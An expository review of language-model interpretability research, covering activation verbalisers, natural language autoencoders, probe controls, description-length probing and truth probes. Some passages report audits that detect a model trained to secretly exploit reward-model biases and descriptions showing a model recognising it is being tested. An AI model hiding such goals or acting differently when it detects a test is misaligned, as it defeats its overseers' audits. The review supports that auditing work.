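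More pretraining made the concepts easier to interpret only up to a point. Huang and colleagues scored them with the automated labelling procedure that researchers use for sparse autoencoder features. Below 36 million tokens, the predictive system's concepts scored higher than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text. With more data, sparse autoencoders that kept 50 concepts per token scored higher, because the predictive system's scores levelled off at around 100 million tokens. Allowing the system more concepts did not help in preliminary tests.

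To find out why the verbaliser levelled off, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the target model's predictions instead of its activations. The autoencoders also levelled off, which suggests that the cause is the prediction objective rather than the verbaliser. The researchers suggest that the objective may be too easy, so it stops providing a useful signal early in training. If so, a reward for predicting behaviour may leave much of an activation unexplained.

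### Rebuilding the activation from words

Both LatentQA and the question stage of a predictive concept decoder need answers that researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their verbaliser writes a description z of an activation h, and a second model, the reconstructor, has to rebuild h from the description alone. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

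L = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The system resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a paragraph of text instead of a list of features. Both parts begin as copies of the target model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, and a trained linear map converts its last activation into the reconstruction of h.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L is the system's loss and L₀ is the loss from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would give 1.

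Untrained copies of the target model gave nonsensical descriptions, so the researchers started with ordinary supervised training. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. At this stage the system explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

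Reinforcement learning then raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8. Ordinary gradient steps can reduce the reconstructor's error, because each description comes with the activation it should produce. But the verbaliser outputs words, and the researchers can't change a word slightly to see whether the error falls. So they have it write several descriptions of the same activation and reward each one with its negative reconstruction error. If three descriptions get rewards of −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, the average is −0.3, so training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

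This reward does not require the text to be readable or true. In early runs without the supervised stage, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising. The researchers now also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning. Writing quality still declined during training, and the rate of confabulation (false details in the descriptions) stayed about the same.

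The lists from Claude Opus 4.5 used in the supervised stage are guesses about what a model would be thinking, and their style persists through the later training. A description may therefore sound like a report of a thought process because of the lists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this stage introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

Training made the descriptions more informative, though sometimes only slightly, as measured by five tests where the researchers knew roughly what the activation should contain. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are better for comparing versions of the system than for proving that it finds something new.

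The main attraction of the method is that researchers don't need to know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. With an Activation Oracle, they would have had to think of the right question in advance, which would have been hard.

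The researchers also counted how often the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the descriptions did so for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and for less than 1% of ordinary chats. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description mentioned a test, so the 26% does not measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. Such tests also have a recognisable format. When the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the target model's activations, the count rose on all six tests they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction. The descriptions are therefore sensitive to a change in the activations, although this steering may also have changed the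 text of the responses.

The most demanding test was an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, and further training taught it to secretly exploit 47 of them. Lindsey and colleagues had studied a model of the same design with attribution graphs. In this audit, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the variant's odd behaviours came from known reward-model biases.

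Agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the invented study directly, and the autoencoder gave no benefit.

The verbaliser in this audit began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the invented study, even though the autoencoder's training text never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the success as revealing what the audited model had learned. Whether that information came from the activation or from the verbaliser's parameters may not matter to an auditor, but it matters for a claim about what the activation contained. Running a verbaliser copied from the original Haiku on the same activations would help to tell these two sources apart.

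The method also requires a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Learning to rebuild activations may not be the best preparation for answering questions about them. The researchers fine-tuned their verbalisers on the LatentQA data and compared them with models previously trained only to reproduce the text before an activation. Both did better than a model with neither kind of earlier training, but training to reproduce text was often competitive and took less compute.

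### Training models to explain their own computations

The correct answers for training an explainer can also come from interpretability experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran established procedures on a target model and trained explainers to predict the results. The explainers answered three types of question: which inputs activate a given feature, how the output changes when an activation is patched in from another prompt, and how the answer changes when a hint such as "Hint: B" is removed. Training uses the usual loss for text, which is small when the explainer gives high probability to the procedure's actual result.

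They wanted to know whether a model is better at explaining itself than another model is. If so, it might have privileged information about itself. The explainer is a trained copy and the target model stays fixed, so this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the explainers predicted the exact result this often:

| Explainer | Patching an activation | Removing a hint |
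|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training clearly matters more than identity for patching. The untrained model predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had balanced the questions so that it changed in about half. This result also fits the hint experiments on written reasoning.

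The trained copy's advantage is real, but it may come from simulating the target model's behaviour rather than from examining its internal computation. For the hint questions, the copy receives the prompt as text. Because it started with the target's parameters, it can estimate the target's answer by working out what it would answer itself, without access to any record of the target's computation.

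For feature descriptions, similarity between the models seems to explain much of the advantage of using a copy of the target model as the explainer. A judge scored explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's features against reference labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. A copy of the model scored 76.2, but its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and a chat version of the same model scored 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a matrix to convert the small model's activations into the large model's format. An explainer apparently needs activations in a format close to its own, and a close relative of the target model can meet that condition as well as a copy can.

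This familiarity reduces the amount of training data needed. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, the Llama copy reached 71–89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B reached 24–66%. Untrained SelfIE scored only 40.1 on the same judge's scale, even though the researchers tried five scalings of each feature and kept the best explanation. Feature labels are expensive to produce, so a trained explainer could help even if it has no special access to its own workings.

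The explainer is also limited by the procedures that produce its training data. These include patching, which gives measurements, and feature labelling, which relies on another model's guesses. The explainer's descriptions predicted features' activity slightly better than the reference labels did, scoring 45.1 against 43.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the labels.

### What the rewards leave open

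| System | What training rewards | What the reward does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes and SelfIE | Nothing, because there is no training | Whether the text comes from the activation or from later computation |
| LatentQA | The known answer to a question about an instruction | Whether the target model acts on the instruction |
| Activation Oracles | Known answers, labels for texts, and neighbouring tokens | Whether the target model uses the information, and when the verbaliser should admit doubt |
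| Predictive concept decoders | The next tokens of a web page, then answers about the user | Whether the concepts are readable, and whether the target model uses them |
| Natural language autoencoders | A description from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation | Whether the description is readable, and whether each claim in it is true |
| Self-explanation training | The result of a labelling, patching or hint-removal procedure | Whether a label is right, and why an intervention had its effect |

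Huang and colleagues' claim that success implies understanding holds best for the patching questions, where the reward depends on what happens inside the target model after a change. In most of the other systems, a verbaliser can earn much of its reward by recovering the prompt from the activations and answering from that, which is called text inversion. It would have learned that the activations preserve the text without learning what the target model does with it.

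A question can also give a verbaliser clues to the answer. If a researcher asks whether the target model thinks the user is Russian, the verbaliser can elaborate on that suggestion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their question-answering models by 10% in either direction. They give more weight to a free description that mentions Russian without prompting.

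It is harder to interpret what an explanation leaves out, because this can depend on the layer being explained. In the audit of the Haiku variant, explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model biases. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network did not, although they often mentioned the specific behaviours. An auditor who used only the later layer would have read many accurate descriptions of the behaviours but missed the motive behind them.

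## Does a probe's score come from the model or from the analysis?

A flexible probe can score well by memorising which label goes with each word, so anyone who uses its score as evidence about the target model has to show that the score is due to the activations rather than to memorisation by the probe.

Memorising works especially well for parts of speech. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that giving each word its most common tag in the training data was right 89.9% of the time on newspaper text. A probe that scores 90% may therefore have learned nothing more than each word's most common tag.

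### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. The task randomly assigns one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each distinct word, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so "copper" might always count as a past-tense verb. The probe can only guess the tag of a word that wasn't in its training set.

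They then compared the probe's accuracy on the two sets of tags:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

For the first layer of ELMo, they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones. The probe therefore had extra capacity that it mostly did not need for the real task but could use to memorise random tags. Training on fewer sentences helped restrain the probe, but dropout, a popular method that switches off units at random during training, did not.

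The problem was worse when the probe had to find which word each word depends on. The random version of the task attached each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, according to a rule fixed for that word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones. A simpler probe was more selective but scored only 89.0% on the real links. Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about syntax may need a more flexible probe, so they don't recommend the simplest probe in every case.

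Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy therefore may not mean that it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it there.

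That explanation weakens their claim that only the probe itself can learn the random tags. The linear probe's score on random tags (accuracy minus selectivity) was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. The probe had the same design on both layers, so the activations must have affected how well it could memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the claim. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite.

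Low selectivity is evidence that a probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on both skill and materials.

### Untrained networks

Another check keeps the real labels and replaces the network. Zhang and Bowman studied LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and were common before transformers. They trained the same kind of probe on a language model and on a network whose parameters still had their random starting values, and they varied the number of labelled sentences. The results for the first layer were:

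| Labelled sentences | Most common tag for each word | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

The untrained network was only 3 points behind with all the labels, but with 1% of them it was 20 points behind and did worse than the table of common tags.

An untrained LSTM still combines each word with the words before and after it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on many examples could recover those neighbouring words and memorise which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from an activation. The probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one. Training had apparently made the exact words harder to recover and their grammar easier, but this is hard to see from a single accuracy figure when the probe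 has a large training set.

A model may have learned something about a property even if a probe scores about as well on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, so the probe probably relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

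### The argument from information theory

All this assumes that a researcher can separate what the activations encode from what the probe has learned. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject this distinction, at least if the purpose of probing is to measure information.

Activations can't hold more information about grammar than the sentence they come from, and Pimentel and colleagues add that they don't hold less, either. An activation consists of many real numbers, and two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same ones. In principle, then, someone could work backwards from the activations to the sentence. If T is the property, S the sentence and R the activations for the whole sentence, the mutual information must be equal:

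I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The amount of information in a model's activations therefore can't show what the model has learned. A randomly initialised network also almost never gives two sentences identical activations, so by this measure its activations contain as much information about grammar as a trained network's.

The argument also contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. A probe's average uncertainty about the labels can't be lower than the true uncertainty that remains given the activations. Apart from sampling error, a probe can therefore only underestimate how much information the activations contain about the labels, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task "a false dichotomy", because a probe measures the information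 by learning to predict the property from the activations.

They object to control tasks for similar reasons. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a probe needs context to tell which. In the control task, the word always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore penalises probes for memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

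Their own measurements show that the argument is incomplete. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, it fell to 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, as if BERT's activations held less information than the fixed vectors.

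If BERT's activations identify the word, they must contain at least as much information as its fastText vector, because anyone who knows the word can look that vector up. Yet the probes found less information in BERT than in fastText in six of the eleven languages tested, though the difference was very small in one. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. The information was present, but their probes, chosen for accuracy, could not learn to extract it from the examples available.

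### Ease of extraction

The usual reply, following Alain and Bengio, is that a probe measures how easy information is to extract rather than how much there is. Ease also matters inside the model, because each layer can perform only a limited computation on the activations it receives. Pimentel and colleagues accept measuring ease as a reasonable aim for probing, but say it requires a rigorous definition of ease, which they do not offer.

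*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can predict labels from a model's activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relationship to the labels, a probe can soon predict most of them, so Alice needs to send very little.

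In the version called the online code, she sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any prediction. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to shorten the next one. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. The total length in bits is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on blocks 1 to i. The sum runs over all blocks after the first.

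Suppose there are 16 words, four possible tags, and blocks of 4, 4 and 8 words. The first block takes 2 bits per word, or 8 bits. If the tags are real, the probe might give the correct tag a probability of 0.5 in the second block and 0.9 in the third. These blocks take 4 × 1 = 4 bits and 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 bits, for a total of 13.2. If the tags are random, the probabilities might be 0.25 and 0.5, so each of the three blocks takes 8 bits, for a total of 24. A probe trained on all 16 words might label every one correctly in both cases, but it would have needed more examples to learn the random tags.

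Voita and Titov repeated the control task with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, it scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. But the online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, but the code was always shorter for the real ones.

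They also used a second code, in which Alice must send the probe as well, so training removes units that don't save more bits than they take to send. The probe's two hidden layers began with 1,000 units each. For ELMo's first layer, 55 and 35 units remained with the real tags, and 272 and 260 with the random ones.

Description length also gives a more detailed comparison with untrained networks. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the parameters above them with random ones. The online code lengths for the first layer, in kilobits, were:

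| Property | Word vectors alone | Untrained layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical dependency | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Role in an event | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, the trained layer shortened the code by 270 kilobits compared with the word vectors alone. The untrained layer shortened it by 168 kilobits, so most of the improvement came from mixing in context, which even random parameters do. For phrases, the trained layer shortened the code by 579 kilobits and the untrained layer by only 68. These results are therefore much stronger evidence that ELMo's training organised its activations by phrase than that it organised them by part of speech.

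The two codes usually agreed, but not always. For coreference at the second layer, the online code was shorter for the trained network than for the untrained one, at 55 kilobits against 65. The code that includes the probe was slightly longer for the trained network, at 56.8 kilobits against 54.3. Whether training made coreference easier to extract from that layer therefore depends on which code is used.

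Description length still depends on the type of probe and the learning procedure. A probe score therefore adds little support to an absolute claim that a model "contains" syntax, since the sentence itself contains the same information. Probe scores better support comparisons between networks. If a given type of probe needs fewer examples to learn phrases from a trained network than from an untrained one, the difference must come from the networks. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks and simple probes as standard practice. They advise caution when a linear probe fails and a more complex one succeeds, because the complex probe may be computing the property itself.

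### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so they can't memorise labels as a probe can. But researchers judge these features by scores, and features from untrained networks can also score well.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the models with random parameters. In one kind of copy, they replaced every matrix with random numbers with the original's mean and variance. They then asked Llama-3.1-70B to label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, they showed Llama passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the feature was active on those tokens.

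The AUROC curves for trained and random copies of the largest Pythia model overlapped. The scores separated the copies better in small models, which fits an earlier Anthropic finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers. The method therefore got worse at distinguishing trained models from random ones as the models approached the sizes people most want to explain.

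One possible reason is that text already has the structure that a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. If an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so that x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of z active. In Heap and colleagues' experiments with small artificial networks, random layers sometimes even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine which of these effects explains the results for Pythia.

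The label scores did not capture one difference between the features of the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. It tended to stay low in the random models, where many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

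A label such as "the word bank" can accurately describe an autoencoder feature in a random transformer, so a high score for the label isn't evidence that the network learned a concept. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they say that autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of autoencoders with dictionaries of 73,728 features. One version had fixed random feature directions, and another had a fixed random encoder, which largely determines when each feature is active. A third version could adjust its feature directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

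This third version came close to a normal autoencoder on every measure. It scored 0.87 against the normal autoencoder's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying text with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the standard measures aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

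However, the third version could still learn a great deal under this restriction. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to some learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's activations, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

The fully fixed versions are a stricter test, and they did worse on some measures. In one comparison, a normal autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations, while one with fixed directions explained 58% and one with a fixed encoder explained 60%. For editing facts, fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training. That score averages success in changing the chosen fact with success in leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

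The criticism is strongest for classification with a single feature, where autoencoders with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as normally trained ones in that comparison. The test picks whichever feature best separates the two classes, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder learned the concept's direction.

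### Choosing what to compare with

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues from results like these that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is that the method would give the same result for a network that had learned nothing.

For a probe, such a test might compare the real network with 99 copies that have different random parameters. The researcher trains the same type of probe on each network. If no copy scores as high as the real network, the p-value is 1/100, meaning a result this extreme would occur at most 1% of the time if the real network were another random one. But a researcher who repeats the test for 32 layers and ten properties runs 320 tests, and about three should reach that p-value by chance if training made no difference.

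The comparison also has to be demanding enough. Heap and colleagues included a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so two occurrences of "bank" had unrelated vectors. Labels for features from this control scored near chance. The random transformers scored much higher, so a researcher who compared them only against this control would have found "interpretable features" in untrained networks. Adebayo and colleagues used random networks to test saliency maps for the same reason.

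Methods that rely on interventions need such comparisons too. For causal abstraction, Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping between variables and activations can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model the researcher chooses. As with a flexible probe, the researcher can then credit the network with structure that came from the mapping.

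Some artefacts can be found without using a random network. When Voita and Titov trained the same probe with different random seeds, the more accurate layer of ELMo changed. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The choice of prompt and implementation details can also change results, as they do for probes that detect whether a model recognises a test.

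A probe may score far higher on the trained network than on any network with random weights and still not detect the property it is named for. For example, training could make the word "not" easier to read from a language model's activations, and a probe for falsehood that relied on that word would then score far higher on the trained network too.

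## Does the score reflect the property or something correlated with it?

Restricting a probe's capacity does not stop it from using a shortcut like the word "not", because the shortcut is simpler than the property. Consider again the 1,000 statements in which "not" appears in 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Suppose a probe has only one adjustable number, a threshold along a direction that records whether "not" occurred. It cannot memorise labels, so it would score about 50% on randomly relabelled statements. Its selectivity would be 40 points, which is very good, even though all of its 90% accuracy on the real labels comes from the word "not".

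A control task cannot show whether a score depends on a correlate, because its random labels have no overlap with the word. To find out, a researcher has to keep the real labels and change or measure the correlate.

### Properties a model encodes but does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a decodable property must have been useful in training. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard data set of 392,702 sentence pairs, the researchers took the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense cannot help a network trained on these pairs, because it never varies. They trained a second network on an equally large random sample, then trained probes for tense on both. They did the same for whether the subject and the object are singular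 or plural. For one type of network, the probes' accuracy was:

| Property | Random training sample | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Memorising verbs and nouns cannot explain the scores, because the probes' training and test sets shared none of the relevant words.

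Much of the information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained on a different task. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense dropped to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training.

The separation in these experiments was imperfect because the automatic rules for labelling tense agreed with an established benchmark only 89% of the time. In a second experiment, the network had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained it less well, and larger probes were not consistently better at finding it.

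Ravichander and colleagues describe such properties as encoded incidentally, meaning that the activations carry them although the task does not require them. They add that a probe shows only that the activations encode something correlated with the property, and cannot identify what it is.

### Usable information beyond a baseline

If a researcher suspects a particular correlate, she can give it to the probe and measure what the activations add. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define this quantity as

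usable information = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R)

Y is the property, B is the baseline (the suspected correlate) and R is the activation. H is the lowest average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that any probe of a chosen type can reach. In practice, the researcher trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation together, then subtracts the second probe's average uncertainty from the first's.

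If we measure only the information that a fixed type of probe can use, we avoid Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion that activations always hold the same information as the sentence. For example, encrypting a document doesn't change its mutual information with its topic, but a linear probe could predict the topic only from the original.

For the 1,000 statements, the uncertainty about truth is 1 bit. A baseline probe that is given only whether "not" occurs reduces it to 0.47 bits. If the activations encode only whether that word occurs, adding them to the baseline leaves the uncertainty at 0.47 bits, so they contribute 0 bits. An ordinary probe would measure 0.53 bits from the same activations. If the activations separate true from false statements perfectly, adding them reduces the uncertainty to 0, so they contribute 0.47 bits.

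Researchers had often trained one probe on the activations and one on the baseline, then compared the scores. This comparison is misleading when the two contain different parts of the property. Suppose half the words in a text are unambiguous, split evenly between nouns and verbs, and the rest are words like "love" that are nouns half the time. Knowing the word, which is the baseline here, reduces the uncertainty about its part of speech from 1 bit to 0.5. An activation that records the part of speech only for the ambiguous words also reduces it to 0.5, so the difference between the scores is 0. The word and the activation together leave no uncertainty, so conditional probing correctly gives 0.5 bits.

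The choice of calculation changed a result about ELMo that Hewitt and Liang had questioned. When Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the score for ELMo's context-free word vectors, the first layer had 0.20 bits of information about part of speech and the second had 0.16. Conditional probing narrowed the gap, with figures of 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, information about part of speech seemed to decline in the upper layers, but the decline was in information that the word vectors already supplied. Conditioning did not change the pattern for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

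Conditional probing controls only for the correlates included in the baseline. If the baseline is word identity, a high result could still come from word order or sentence length.

### Predicting activations from several properties

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen and colleagues use an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction by predicting the activations from several sets of properties at once with a linear regression. To measure what one set contributes, they remove it, fit the regression again and calculate how much the unexplained share of variance rises. If that share is 0.40 with all the sets and 0.43 without syntax, syntax contributes 0.03 that the other sets cannot replace. Unlike probe accuracies, these contributions are on a common scale.

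For BERT and two versions of a speech model, removing either syntax or vocabulary increased the unexplained share, and removing vocabulary increased it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that word identity cannot explain everything probes find about syntax. However, their syntactic set includes each word's position and the sentence's length in words. BERT adds a position vector to its input, so some of the contribution credited to syntax may come from position alone.

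Another test used a speech model trained to recognise speakers. A probe could still identify speech sounds from the model's top layers with some success, but removing phonetic properties from the encoding probe barely increased the share of variation in the activations that it left unexplained. Information can therefore be decodable from activations while accounting for very little of their variation.

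Shen and colleagues say that the encoding probe is observational, so it cannot establish causal mechanisms or a property's role in the model's computation. A linear regression may also miss nonlinear relationships, and omitted properties can still matter. The researchers advise caution in ranking the sets, because a set's measured contribution depends partly on how many numbers it contains and how detailed they are.

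### Truth, likelihood and negation

Researchers have mostly tested truth probes on statements where a suspected correlate of truth doesn't match truth itself. Marks and Tegmark measured one such correlate, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement's text. Its correlation with truth was 0.85 for simple statements about cities and −0.63 for their negated versions. For statements about Spanish vocabulary, the correlation was 0.95, and −0.89 when they were negated. This reversal explains why their probes for likely text did worse than chance on negated statements.

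They suggest that a probe might also pick up close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". Negation also reverses the relation between association and truth, because "Beijing is not in China" is false. If the training data contain both affirmative and negated statements, association no longer predicts the label. Adding the negated statements about cities improved the probes, mostly on other negated statements.

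In the same study's interventions on LLaMA-2-13B, the direction learned from the cities dataset scored 0.77 on false Spanish statements, only slightly higher than the 0.70 for a direction learned from likely and unlikely non-factual text. Marks and Tegmark attribute the small difference to the strong correlation between likelihood and truth in the Spanish statements, so a test on those statements cannot separate the two well.

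Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that a probe for truth failed severely on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network trained on statements about six topics, and applied it to LLaMA-30B. At one late layer, it classified 82.1% of scientific statements correctly but only 37.3% of their negations. They then added the affirmative scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 56.8%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly more general cases.

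The choice of layer explains some of the disagreement about negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on those facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, however, their AUROC was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Testing the probes only on affirmative facts would not have revealed it. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of the network, but their probes were also more flexible than those in *The Geometry of Truth*, so depth may not be the only reason for the different results.

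### Probes trained without labels

Labels come from people, who may be wrong or may not know what a model knows. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find a model's knowledge without them. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe on their activations. With p⁺ and p⁻ as the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions, the loss for each question is

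L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, as they should. The second prevents the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. The method assumes that few features other than knowledge meet both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet these conditions. For example, if some questions end with "Banana", a probe can assign p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to those questions and the reverse to all others. Both terms are then 0 for every question, although the probe has learned only which questions end with "Banana".

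The theorem does not show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods also found the added words.

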